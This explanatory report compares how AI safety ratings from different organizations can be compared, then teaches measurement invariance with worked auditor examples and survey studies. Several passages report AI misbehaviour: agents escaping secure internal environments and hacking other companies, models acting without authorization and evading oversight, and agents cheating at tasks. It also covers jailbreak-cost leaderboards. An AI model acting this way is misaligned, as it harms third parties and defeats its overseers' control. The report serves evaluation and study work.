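# Comparing AI risk and safety ratings across organizations that measure them differently

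## Who rates the safety of AI, and what does each rating score?

An AI safety rating is a published judgment of how safe an AI system is or how carefully its developer manages the risks. Nonprofits, universities, security firms, governments and AI developers issue them as letter grades, percentages, ranks and, in one case, dollar amounts. Most cover "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the companies that build them.

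Two ratings published in July 2026 could both be read as showing whether OpenAI's or Google's AI is safer. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. Their grades averaged to a C for both OpenAI (2.28 on a scale with a maximum of 4.3) and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (2.01). The gap was much wider in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Its staff estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable "jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and so obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They estimated under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

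Both results can be right, because a company can have a decent whistleblowing channel and still release a model with a filter that lets harmful content through. The Institute's reviewers read evidence about companies, such as how a firm protects whistleblowers and whom it lets test a model before release. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and examined the responses.

### Practices, models and deployed systems

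Current AI safety ratings score three things: a company's practices, a model's behavior, and a deployed system or agent.

A company's practices include both what it does and what it promises to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the promises. They used 65 weighted criteria to rate the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published documents that set out how a developer will manage catastrophic risk. The scores measure what each framework commits the company to do, and the company may do more or less than that. The Future of Life Institute's index also covers frameworks, but a separate part of it covers risk assessments that companies have carried out.

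Some ratings score a model's behavior, meaning how it replies to prompts. Testers send the same prompts to many models and count the replies they consider harmful. It is often unclear what counts as part of the model, even though behavior looks like the most clearly defined of the three things that ratings score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' online services, including any filters the developers run there. It tests open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would use them in that form. That reasoning seems fair, but the index does not score the setup of a firm that plans to run an open model behind its own filter.

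A deployed system is the model together with everything around it. For an agent, that includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as well as answer. Ratings cover deployed systems least. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with high autonomy. One of its case studies is Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes Comet as one of the most autonomous and least transparent browser agents in the survey.

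*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes confusing these objects as an abstraction error, in which someone evaluates one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system or organization. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Events in the summer of 2026 supported this argument. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Tests of public chatbots would not have covered this behavior.

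A single score can also combine evidence about companies and their models. The Future of Life Institute counts several model benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) among the evidence for its company grades. The institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports average scores of 0.79 out of 1 for Alibaba's model and 0.74 for Google's. Alibaba still got a D- and Google a C in that winter's edition of the index, because the benchmark was one indicator among dozens. The institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) has no scores for the models of Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, so the reviewers had less evidence about those two companies' models than about the other six companies' models.

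### Developers, outsiders and operators

A rater, the organization that issues a rating, is often the model's own developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies for judging and limiting the risks of their own models. Developers also report on what their models have done. The Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) covers six reports that OpenAI disclosed in September on model behavior, including acting without authorization and evading oversight. A developer sees more of its model than anyone else does, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework". FAR.AI's staff also observe that developers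 usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model improved but not how it compares with a competitor's.

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside raters work from public information and publicly accessible products. Developers that give an assessor more access do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

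An outside rater may have commercial interests and may keep its methods private. On 2 December 2026, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker in the title is most likely Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan, an AI security company (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), keeps its test items private so that they do not leak into training data. Governments can disclose even less. Hiscott and colleagues reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that the UK's AI Safety Institute published results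 for five language models without naming them.

The remaining kind of rater is the operator, a company that runs agents built on someone else's model, such as a bank that uses a purchased model for customer service. The bank decides which accounts the agent can open, which payments it can make and when a person has to approve, so it is better placed than anyone to rate the agent. But operators' own ratings are hard to find in public. An operator that cites the model developer's published scores instead is providing a rating of the model rather than of the agent it runs.

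The table sets out the main ratings in use in late 2026, with the agent survey added because so little else covers deployed agents.

| Rater | Object | Evidence used | Form of the score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Practices of nine companies | Public documents, benchmark results, company survey | Letter grade, with a number from 0 to 4.3 | July 2026 |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Published safety frameworks of twelve companies | Text of the frameworks | Weighted score on 65 criteria | December 2025 |
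| Artificial Analysis | Model behavior, with the developer's filters if the model is proprietary | Replies to harmful and harmless requests | Composite of refusal and compliance rates | December 2026 |
| FAR.AI (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | Safeguards of four models | Automated jailbreak attempts | Estimated dollars to find a reusable jailbreak | July 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Model behavior, including models acting as agents | Private benchmarks, attacks from public contests | Percentage of attempts or runs that go wrong | Updated December 2026 |
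| OpenAI, as a developer (Associated Press) | Behavior of AI models | The company's own observations | Written reports | September 2026 |
| Academic survey (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*) | Deployed agents | Developers' disclosures | Record of what each developer discloses | 2026 |

Even the two rows that come closest to scoring agents cover different things. Gray Swan's researchers write their own scenarios and test many models on them. Their benchmark on how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks has 25 scenarios. The academic survey covers finished products, but it records disclosures, which cannot show how often a product misbehaves.

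### The parts of a rating

Comparing ratings requires a few terms from testing theory. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, can illustrate all of them.

A rating's **construct** is the property it is meant to measure. For FORTRESS, this is roughly resistance to misuse, meaning how far a model withholds information that someone could use to do harm. Testers infer this from the model's replies because they can't observe it directly.

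An **item** is one element of the test. In Scale AI's FORTRESS, each item has a harmful prompt and its own set of four to seven expert-written yes/no questions about whether a reply contains usable help. FORTRESS pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to replicate a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. In a company scorecard, the items are criteria, such as whether a firm has published a whistleblowing policy.

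The **grader** is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as safe. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, uses three language models from different developers as graders and takes their majority answer to each question. If the majority answers yes to two of an item's five questions, the reply gets a harm score of 40%. The tested model's risk score is the average harm score over all the harmful prompts. A fourth language model reads the replies to the 500 harmless prompts and decides which are refusals.

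The **instrument** is the whole procedure, including the prompts, question lists, graders, averaging rule, and conditions under which the model answered. Changing the grading model creates a new instrument, even if every prompt stays the same. The **rater** is the organization that publishes the result, in this case Scale AI. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of FORTRESS as one of five components in its index, so two raters can use mostly the same items and still publish different numbers.

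The construct is the easiest of these terms to get wrong, because raters use "safety" and "risk" loosely. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* shows why the two should be kept separate. The project gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. Models that reason step by step before answering were far more capable than the others but about equally safe, and they made up most of the group with the worst combinations of high capability and low safety. A weak model that answers every question about nerve agents does badly on safety, but it may pose little risk if most of its answers are wrong.

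### Who relies on the ratings

Newspapers bring these ratings to their widest audience, but the coverage tends to blur what was rated. When The Independent reported on an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, it accurately introduced OpenAI as the creator of ChatGPT, but a reader could easily mistake the company's grade for a grade of the chatbot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* was more careful, noting that the reviewers' criticism of military contracts is "not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe".

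The mistake is more serious for buyers. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help people choose a model for their purposes. A hospital that saw in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google both had Cs, and so treated their models as interchangeable, would have missed a more than fortyfold difference in the estimated cost of a jailbreak. The hospital could just as easily make the opposite mistake of relying only on the jailbreak cost, which doesn't show whether a supplier would admit to an incident.

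Regulators and legislators have begun to use such material. Stelling and colleagues note that emerging laws treat companies' safety frameworks as a way to hold them accountable. FAR.AI proposes its minimum standard for safeguards as a condition of public procurement and a guide for allocating scarce testing money. An agency that assumed a company with a well-written framework also had a well-defended model could send its testers to the wrong company. Legislators also ask evaluators for information directly. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (September 2026), METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed".

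Insurers have to estimate an AI system's risk to price a policy. Brundage and colleagues count them among the parties that need a way to verify developers' claims, and recommend that governments buying frontier AI require explicit insurance cover for AI risks. How often a model refuses harmful requests would be a poor basis for setting the premium on the bank's customer-service agent. The insured losses would come mainly from payments the agent should not have made, and those depend on the permissions the bank gave it, which refusal tests don't examine.

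## What must hold before scores from two raters can be compared?

A buyer can compare scores from two raters only if a given score means the same level of safety whichever rater gave it. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they developed it for ability tests and questionnaires, where people of equal ability from different groups, such as women and men, might get different scores on the same test. For AI ratings, the groups are the sets of systems that each rater scored.

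Suppose two auditors score AI systems for safety. Auditor A's score is 10 + 8s and auditor B's is 30 + 4s, where s is a system's true level of safety, which nobody can observe directly. A rates a system with s = 3.5 and gives it 38. B rates a less safe system, with s = 3, and gives it 42. A buyer who picks the higher score gets the less safe system. Yet each auditor ranks systems correctly, since A would have given the less safe system 34 and B would have given the safer one 44.

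The buyer sees only the scores, 38 and 42. Hirschfeld and von Brachel describe the same difficulty in comparing groups' average scores. If the relation between construct and score may vary from group to group, a gap between the averages can come from a difference in the construct or in that relation.

### Meredith's definition

The standard definition is in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, the text of his presidential address to the Psychometric Society. He credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Scores X are measurement invariant with respect to a grouping V if

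F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all possible x, w and v.

Here w is the level of the construct, v is the group, such as a person's sex or, for AI ratings, the auditor, and F is the probability of a score of x or lower. The probability on the left may depend on both the construct and the group, while the one on the right depends only on the construct. When the two are equal, knowing who audited a system doesn't help predict its score if you already know how safe the system is.

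The two auditors break this rule. A system with s = 3 gets 34 from A and 42 from B, so changing the auditor changes its score by eight points.

Invariance doesn't require the two groups to have the same average score. If B's clients build safer systems than A's, B's scores should be higher. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing comparable scores with equal ones. A finding of invariance also applies only to the grouping that researchers examined. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once researchers split each sex by age. Two auditors' scores could likewise be comparable for chatbots but not for coding agents.

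### The factor model

Nobody can check the definition directly, because nobody observes w. Researchers therefore assume a simple form for the relation between construct and score, called the factor model:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is at zero. The loading is how many points each additional unit of the construct adds. The error is whatever else moves the score. Auditor A has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 8, and auditor B has an intercept of 30 and a loading of 4.

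Each item has its own equation. Suppose A's total is the sum of three items: refusing requests for help with weapons (2 + 2s), withstanding jailbreaks (4 + 3s) and protecting private data (4 + 3s). The sum is 10 + 8s, as before.

Researchers need several items because a total alone is ambiguous. B's 42 could be 30 + 4 × 3, but it could just as well be 10 + 8 × 4, from an auditor exactly like A who had rated a safer system. With several items, researchers can also look at how the items move together. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the construct, then

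covariance of two items = first loading × second loading × variance of the construct.

If s has a variance of 1 among A's systems, the covariance is 6 between the weapons and jailbreak items, 6 between weapons and privacy, and 9 between jailbreak and privacy. Suppose another auditor's covariances were twice as large, at 12, 12 and 18. These would fit the same loadings and a set of systems that vary more in safety. Covariances of 6, 2 and 3 would not fit the same loadings, because they would suggest a loading of 1 on the privacy item, where A's is 3.

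An item's average equals its intercept plus its loading times the average level of the construct, so the evidence about intercepts comes from the averages. Meredith, for example, analyzed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old. The men and women differed on a test of general information by more than their underlying abilities could explain, which means that in the factor model the test had a different intercept for each sex. He was almost certain that the cause was the men's higher level of education.

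### Four levels of equivalence

Researchers divide equivalence into four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table shows what happens to the two auditors as their loadings and then their intercepts become equal.

| Version | Auditor A | Auditor B | A's score for the safer system (s = 3.5) | B's score for the less safe system (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 + 8s | 30 + 4s | 38 | 42 |
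| Equal loadings | 10 + 8s | 30 + 8s | 38 | 54 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | 10 + 8s | 10 + 8s | 38 | 34 |

**Configural equivalence** requires the same items to reflect the same constructs in every group, though the loadings may differ in size. Meredith also requires each loading to have the same sign in every group and the zero loadings to be in the same places. The original auditors meet this condition, since both scores rise with safety and depend on nothing else. They would fail it if B's privacy item mostly reflected how well a developer had documented its system. Configural equivalence permits only a comparison of structure. Leitgöb and colleagues say it allows no meaningful comparison of scores across groups.

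Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example of a failure at this level. They gave a standard human personality test to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, 100 times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, should reflect open-mindedness and little else. Its loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 for GPT-4, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in the model's. None of the item's loadings for GPT-4 reached .30, the usual minimum for treating an item as a sign of a trait. The analysis compared a group of people with one model answering repeatedly, and the researchers had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them. Even with these limits, the result still rules out reading GPT-4's score on that item as a human score.

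**Metric equivalence** also requires equal loadings. Without it, even improvements are hard to compare. Suppose one of A's clients gains six points after a round of fixes and one of B's clients gains five. A's client appears to have improved more, but its true gain is 0.75 units, while B's client's is 1.25. If B's loading were raised to 8, the gains would be comparable, because eight points would mean one unit of safety from either auditor.

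Metric equivalence also lets researchers compare how strongly the construct is associated with other variables. Leitgöb and colleagues limit this to unstandardized associations, meaning covariances and regression slopes. If every extra million dollars of testing raised true safety by half a unit, the original auditors A and B would report gains of four and two points, and an agency might conclude that testing works better for A's clients. If their loadings were equal, both auditors would report a gain of four points.

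Levels are still not comparable. In this example the reversal gets worse, because the less safe system now leads by 16 points instead of four. But the gap between the auditors is now constant, with B scoring 20 points higher than A at every level of safety. The original auditors' lines crossed at s = 5, so B scored higher below that point and A scored higher above it.

**Scalar equivalence** requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Once B's intercept falls to 10, the safer system scores 38 and the less safe one 34, and the four-point gap correctly represents half a unit of safety. Scalar equivalence is the minimum needed to compare one rater's absolute scores with another's, or to compare the averages of two groups.

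**Strict equivalence** also requires equal error variances. Suppose both auditors now use 10 + 8s plus some random error, and a buyer accepts any system that scores 40 or more. A system with s = 3.5 has an expected score of 38 from either auditor. If the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for A and 10 for B, the system has a 16% chance of passing with A and a 42% chance with B, which gives its developer a reason to hire B.

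Researchers disagree about whether this last level is necessary. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for it, because unequal errors don't directly affect comparisons of group averages or associations. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in an article on comparing countries' test results, treat strict equivalence as necessary for comparing constructs. Meredith called it essential for the practical user of tests, because without it equally qualified applicants can have different chances of selection. The disagreement is largely about what the scores are used for. Errors tend to cancel out in an average over many systems, but Meredith's concern applies to a buyer choosing a model or a regulator applying a threshold, because they decide about one system at a time.

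Two raters can appear to have different loadings even when they use the same standard. Meredith describes a case in which scores follow an S-shaped curve. Researchers who fit a straight line to one stretch of the curve get a steep slope in the middle and a shallow one near either end. Two auditors using the same test could therefore get different loadings if one rated mainly middling systems and the other mainly excellent ones. Percentage scores are prone to this because they cannot go above 100.

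### Testing for equivalence

The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the factor model to all the groups at once. Researchers start with a model that has the same structure in every group but lets the loadings and intercepts differ. An acceptable fit supports configural equivalence. Next they require the loadings to be equal across groups and refit the model, then do the same with the intercepts and, if they want to test strict equivalence, the error variances. These models are nested, meaning each is a restricted version of the one before. Adding a restriction can't improve the fit, so researchers check how much worse it gets.

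The oldest measure of misfit is chi-square, which grows with the distance between the averages and covariances in the data and those the model implies. Chi-square rises when parameters are required to be equal across groups, and researchers calculate how likely a rise at least that large would be if the parameters really were equal. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng 2026) applied this sequence of tests to a survey scale of authoritarianism that asked Black and White Americans to choose between qualities they wanted in a child, such as independence or respect for elders. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, the starting model fitted well, with a chi-square of 48.7 on 40 degrees of freedom (the expected chi-square of an exactly correct model equals its degrees of freedom). Requiring equal loadings added little misfit (p = .43). Requiring equal thresholds, the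 counterpart of intercepts for answers that fall into categories, added much more (p = .001). The scale therefore had metric but not scalar equivalence.

Zheng found the same pattern in three other surveys, though the evidence from two of them is weaker. In those two, chi-square was already above 2,800 on 40 degrees of freedom before Zheng forced any parameters to be equal. Either the starting model fitted them badly or the samples were so large that small misfits produced a high chi-square.

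The main weakness of chi-square is that, in a large enough sample, a trivial difference between groups produces a significant result. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold looked for a better measure. They simulated two groups, added equality constraints and measured how 20 fit indexes changed. They recommended three measures, including the change in the comparative fit index (CFI), which did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Researchers commonly take a drop in CFI of more than .01 as evidence against equivalence.

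The CFI compares a model with a baseline model in which the items are unrelated to each other. For each model, researchers subtract the degrees of freedom from chi-square to get the excess misfit. The CFI is 1 minus the ratio of the model's excess to the baseline's. Suppose the baseline for the two auditors has an excess of 1,000:

| Model | Excess misfit | CFI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure only | 30 | .970 | – |
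| Equal loadings | 36 | .964 | .006 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | 58 | .942 | .022 |

The auditors' ratings meet the usual cutoff for metric equivalence but not for scalar equivalence. A drop of .01 means the constraint has added misfit equal to one percent of the baseline's excess.

Many researchers also check the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, which is based on the excess misfit divided by the degrees of freedom and the sample size. Higher values mean worse fit, and the usual limit is a rise of .015. That limit comes from *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007), which reported two further simulation studies. In them, CFI and RMSEA were about equally sensitive to unequal loadings, unequal intercepts and unequal error variances.

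These cutoffs are conventions, and other simulations have suggested different ones. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated non-equivalent data and found that a much stricter CFI limit of .002 worked well. Under that limit, the auditors would also fail the test of equal loadings. Cheung and Rensvold's simulation had only two groups, so it offers less support for using their cutoff on a dozen raters at once. Researchers still argue over whether the tests are too strict.

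No cutoff would reveal a bias that affects every item evenly. The construct has no natural unit, so researchers fix its average and spread in one group and estimate them in the other. Suppose the original auditor B scores the weapons item as 7 + s and the other two items as 11.5 + 1.5s each, for a total of 30 + 4s. These formulas are identical to A's if B's systems have a safety level of 2.5 + 0.5s instead of s. Researchers who compared A's set of systems with B's would therefore find perfect scalar equivalence. They would place B's system at 4 when its true level is 3, and wrongly conclude that it was safer than A's. They could catch the error only with information from outside the two sets of scores, such as a few systems that both auditors had rated. Meredith called the various forms of invariance useful "idealizations" and said that nobody can finally establish that they exist in real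 measurement.

### Partial equivalence

Often all but a few items behave the same way in both groups. Researchers can then keep the equality constraints on those items and drop them for the rest, which gives partial equivalence. The usual minimum for partial metric equivalence is two items whose loadings are equal across groups. For partial scalar equivalence, those two items also need equal intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues trace these minimums to papers from 1989 and 1998.

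In the version of the auditor example with equal loadings, B is 20 points more generous than A. Suppose all 20 points come from the privacy item, because B passes systems that leak only part of a record. If A's systems have an average safety of 3 and B's an average of 4, the item averages are as follows.

| Item | A's average | B's average | Gap | Gap divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (loading 2) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
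| Jailbreaks (loading 3) | 13 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Privacy (loading 3) | 13 | 36 | 23 | 7.7 |

B's systems are one unit ahead on both the weapons and jailbreak items, which is correct. The privacy item gives a very different gap, so researchers would let its intercept differ and estimate the true gap from the other two. Relying on those two items also corrects the comparison of the two individual systems. A's safer system totals 38 and B's less safe one totals 54, but on the weapons and jailbreak items alone, A's system leads by 23.5 to 21.

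The two published totals are no more comparable than before. A buyer needs either a score estimated from the model or the results for each item, and a rater that publishes only a total provides neither.

One equivalent item is mathematically enough to fix the scale, but researchers then have to assume that the item is equivalent. If they had assumed this about the privacy item, they would have put B's systems nearly eight units ahead. A second item provides a check, but not a conclusive one, because two items can share the same bias.

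Zheng's study shows how much the choice matters. To compare authoritarianism between Black and White respondents, Zheng added four reference items on other subjects, such as whether people enjoy complex thinking, and used them to put both groups' scores on the same scale. In a simulation where the reference items were equivalent by design, this method recovered the true difference between groups better than a simple average of the answers. In the real surveys, the reference items had equal loadings in all four but passed the test of equal thresholds in only one, the 2016 election study. Zheng argues that equal loadings are enough for reference items. That is hard to accept when comparing levels, because two auditors with equal loadings can still score the same system 20 points apart. The finding that Black respondents scored higher on authoritarianism even after the correction is therefore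 most secure for the 2016 election study.

### Pass-or-fail items

Many AI safety tests score each response simply as safe or unsafe. A straight line is a poor description of such items, since it eventually predicts a chance of passing below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a system with safety level s passes an item is

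P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the level of safety at which a system has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that level. With a = 1.5 and b = 3, a system passes 18% of the time at a safety level of s = 2, 50% at s = 3 and 82% at s = 4.

The two parameters correspond to those of the factor model. Multiplying out a(s − b) gives −ab + as, which has the form of an intercept plus a loading times the construct. Discrimination (a) acts as the loading, and difficulty (b) acts as the intercept with its sign reversed, so a harder item has a lower intercept. The correspondence extends to equivalence. Meredith states that for a closely related S-shaped curve, an item has the same curve in every group only if the continuous responses behind the pass-or-fail results are strictly equivalent. Reise, Widaman and Pugh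 (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China and concluded that researchers need full or partial invariance to put two groups on a common scale.

An item has differential item functioning when it is harder or easier for one group of systems than for another that is equal on the construct. A gap in pass rates alone could mean that one group is safer, so researchers have to compare systems at the same level of the construct.

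Suppose auditor A's jailbreak item has the values above, and auditor B uses the same prompt with a more lenient grader, which lowers the difficulty to 2. A system at s = 3 passes 82% of the time with B and 50% with A. B's version is easier at every level of safety, which psychologists call uniform differential item functioning. If B's grader is erratic instead, the discrimination might fall to 0.5 while the difficulty stays at 3. Then a system at s = 2 passes 38% of the time with B and 18% with A, but one at s = 4 passes 62% of the time with B and 82% with A. This is nonuniform differential item functioning. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for it, because B's version raises the pass rates of less safe systems and lowers those of safer ones.

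Leitgöb and colleagues describe a common test that checks whether group membership still predicts the answer to an item after researchers account for the construct. The standard form assumes equal loadings across groups, so it can detect the lenient grader but not the erratic one.

In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the authoritarian answer to Zheng's items at a lower level of underlying authoritarianism than White respondents did. In one 2008 survey, the reverse was true for three of the four items, so a correction based on one survey would have made the comparison worse in another.

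Meredith thought that such differences usually arise because the item also reflects a second trait that the test's makers did not mean to measure. For instance, a model's result on a jailbreak prompt in Zulu might depend on how well it understands Zulu as well as on its safeguards. A model that understood too little Zulu to give a harmful answer would pass, and would look safer than a fluent model with equally strong safeguards.

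### Equivalence and validity

Equivalence does not show that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what its makers intend. Under the definition Sühr and colleagues adopt, a score is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. They treat invariance as necessary for a valid comparison between populations. It is not sufficient, because the tests described above check only whether the items behave the same way in each group, not what the items have in common.

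Suppose auditors A and B both rely on a grader that counts any reply beginning with an apology as safe. Their item scores would rise and fall together, with the same loadings, intercepts and error variances, so the scores would pass at all four levels. But they would measure politeness, and a model that apologized and then explained how to make a nerve agent would get full marks from both auditors.

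To rule this out, researchers need evidence from outside the scores. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's parameters, training data or context and see whether the scores change as the theory predicts. If removing a model's safeguards left its safety score unchanged, the score would not be measuring the safeguards, even if the two auditors agreed closely.

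## How often do equivalence tests fail in practice, and does failure matter?

Researchers who compare many countries expect equivalence tests to fail. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* reports tests of several scales from a survey of 71,922 people. The scales for trust in scientists, populist attitudes toward science and outspokenness about science all fell short of metric equivalence. For the trust scale, the paper calls this "typical for multi-country models".

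Comparisons within one country can go much better. *Psychometric properties and population norms of the Brief Symptom Inventory-18 (BSI-18)* reports tests of an 18-item symptom questionnaire in a representative German sample. The questionnaire passed at every level between men and women, between younger and older people, and between people above and below screening cutoffs for depression and anxiety, and no step changed the CFI by more than .002. But Zheng's authoritarianism scale failed the scalar step between Black and White Americans, so comparisons within one country can fail too.

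These results are too few to give a failure rate, and counting published passes would probably make the scales look better than they are. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers inherited from factor analysis a habit of accepting the configural model without testing it properly, and describes "a substantial backlog of deficient assessments". Test results also depend on the researchers' choices, as three studies show.

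### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) used the science survey to rank countries by how trustworthy people consider scientists. Egypt came first and Albania last. Respondents answered 12 questions, three each about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) examined whether the answers could support such a ranking.

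They first fitted the four-factor model in each country separately. With survey weights, which adjust each sample to its country's mix of age, sex and education, 37 of the 68 countries reached an acceptable fit and 24 met a stricter standard. Without weights, 56 reached an acceptable fit and 34 met the stricter standard. This large effect on fit is awkward, because the weights are meant to correct the makeup of the sample.

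Yang and Ma then tested all 68 countries together. Requiring equal loadings lowered the weighted CFI from .956 to .950, which they accepted. Requiring equal intercepts lowered it further to .921, a drop almost three times the usual limit. The scale still failed when they kept only the 24 best-fitting countries, with a drop of .020.

The survey's own team had rejected equal loadings for the same scale on the basis of statistical significance, whereas Yang and Ma relied on changes in fit indexes. In Yang and Ma's weighted analysis, requiring equal loadings raised chi-square by about 1,300 for 536 added degrees of freedom. With almost 70,000 respondents, that rise is highly significant, but CFI fell by only .006.

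A partial model did not converge, so Yang and Ma used alignment, which estimates group averages while letting some items behave differently. In their main analysis, it gave acceptable results for benevolence and openness but not for competence or integrity. They therefore dropped half the questionnaire and compared three rankings.

| Rankings compared | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change | Rank correlation |
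|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 items, and 6 items after alignment | 62 of 68 | 3 places | 15 places | .971 |
| All 12 items, and the same 6 items without alignment | 62 of 68 | 3 places | 15 places | .971 |
| 6 items without alignment, and 6 items after it | 36 of 68 | 1 place | 11 places | .995 |

Correcting for non-equivalence changed the rank of 62 of 68 countries, but dropping the six items changed just as many, and the correction itself typically moved a country by one place. Egypt, India and Nigeria kept the top three positions throughout the main analysis, while Uruguay fell from 41st to 56th. The weights could matter more than either change. Ethiopia ranked 66th on the aligned score with weights and 37th without them.

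Dropping competence may not have been necessary. Yang and Ma ran the alignment method on six combinations of countries and weights. Integrity failed in all six, but competence failed only in the weighted analysis of all 68 countries. Albania was the only country with unequal loadings in that analysis, and it had 343 respondents and the worst weighted fit of any country.

The choice of items also affected a finding about who trusts scientists. Cologna and colleagues had found lower trust among people with populist attitudes toward science, but this association disappeared when Yang and Ma used the aligned six-item score. The aligned and unaligned six-item scores did not differ significantly in their associations, so the change again came mainly from dropping items. The association remained negative in the 37 countries with acceptable weighted fit, where Yang and Ma could keep competence in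 the score.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, and three were lethal, the most extreme being a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

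The researchers tested the six items as one scale and then as two, with separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses. They applied the usual CFI limit of .01.

| Model | CFI with equal loadings | CFI with equal intercepts too | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | .980 | .965 | .015 | Fails |
| Two factors | .986 | .977 | .009 | Passes |

Both rows use the same answers. Suppose people in one country accept military AI in general but are unusually wary of lethal uses. A one-factor model has only one level of support for each country, so the low ratings of lethal uses show up as low intercepts, which count as a measurement problem. A two-factor model has a separate level of support for lethal uses, so the same low ratings count as a real difference of opinion. The test is also easier for the two-factor model to pass, because it has a second average to adjust in each country.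 Equal intercepts impose 32 restrictions on it, compared with 40 on the one-factor model.

It is hard to say which model is right. The two-factor model fitted slightly better, but its factors correlated at .96, so people who supported non-lethal uses nearly always supported lethal ones. Jungherr and colleagues call the pass borderline. The result also depends on the index used. RMSEA rose by .011 for one factor and .008 for two, so both models would have passed under the usual limit of .015, but they would have failed under Meade, Johnson and Braddy's stricter CFI limit of .002.

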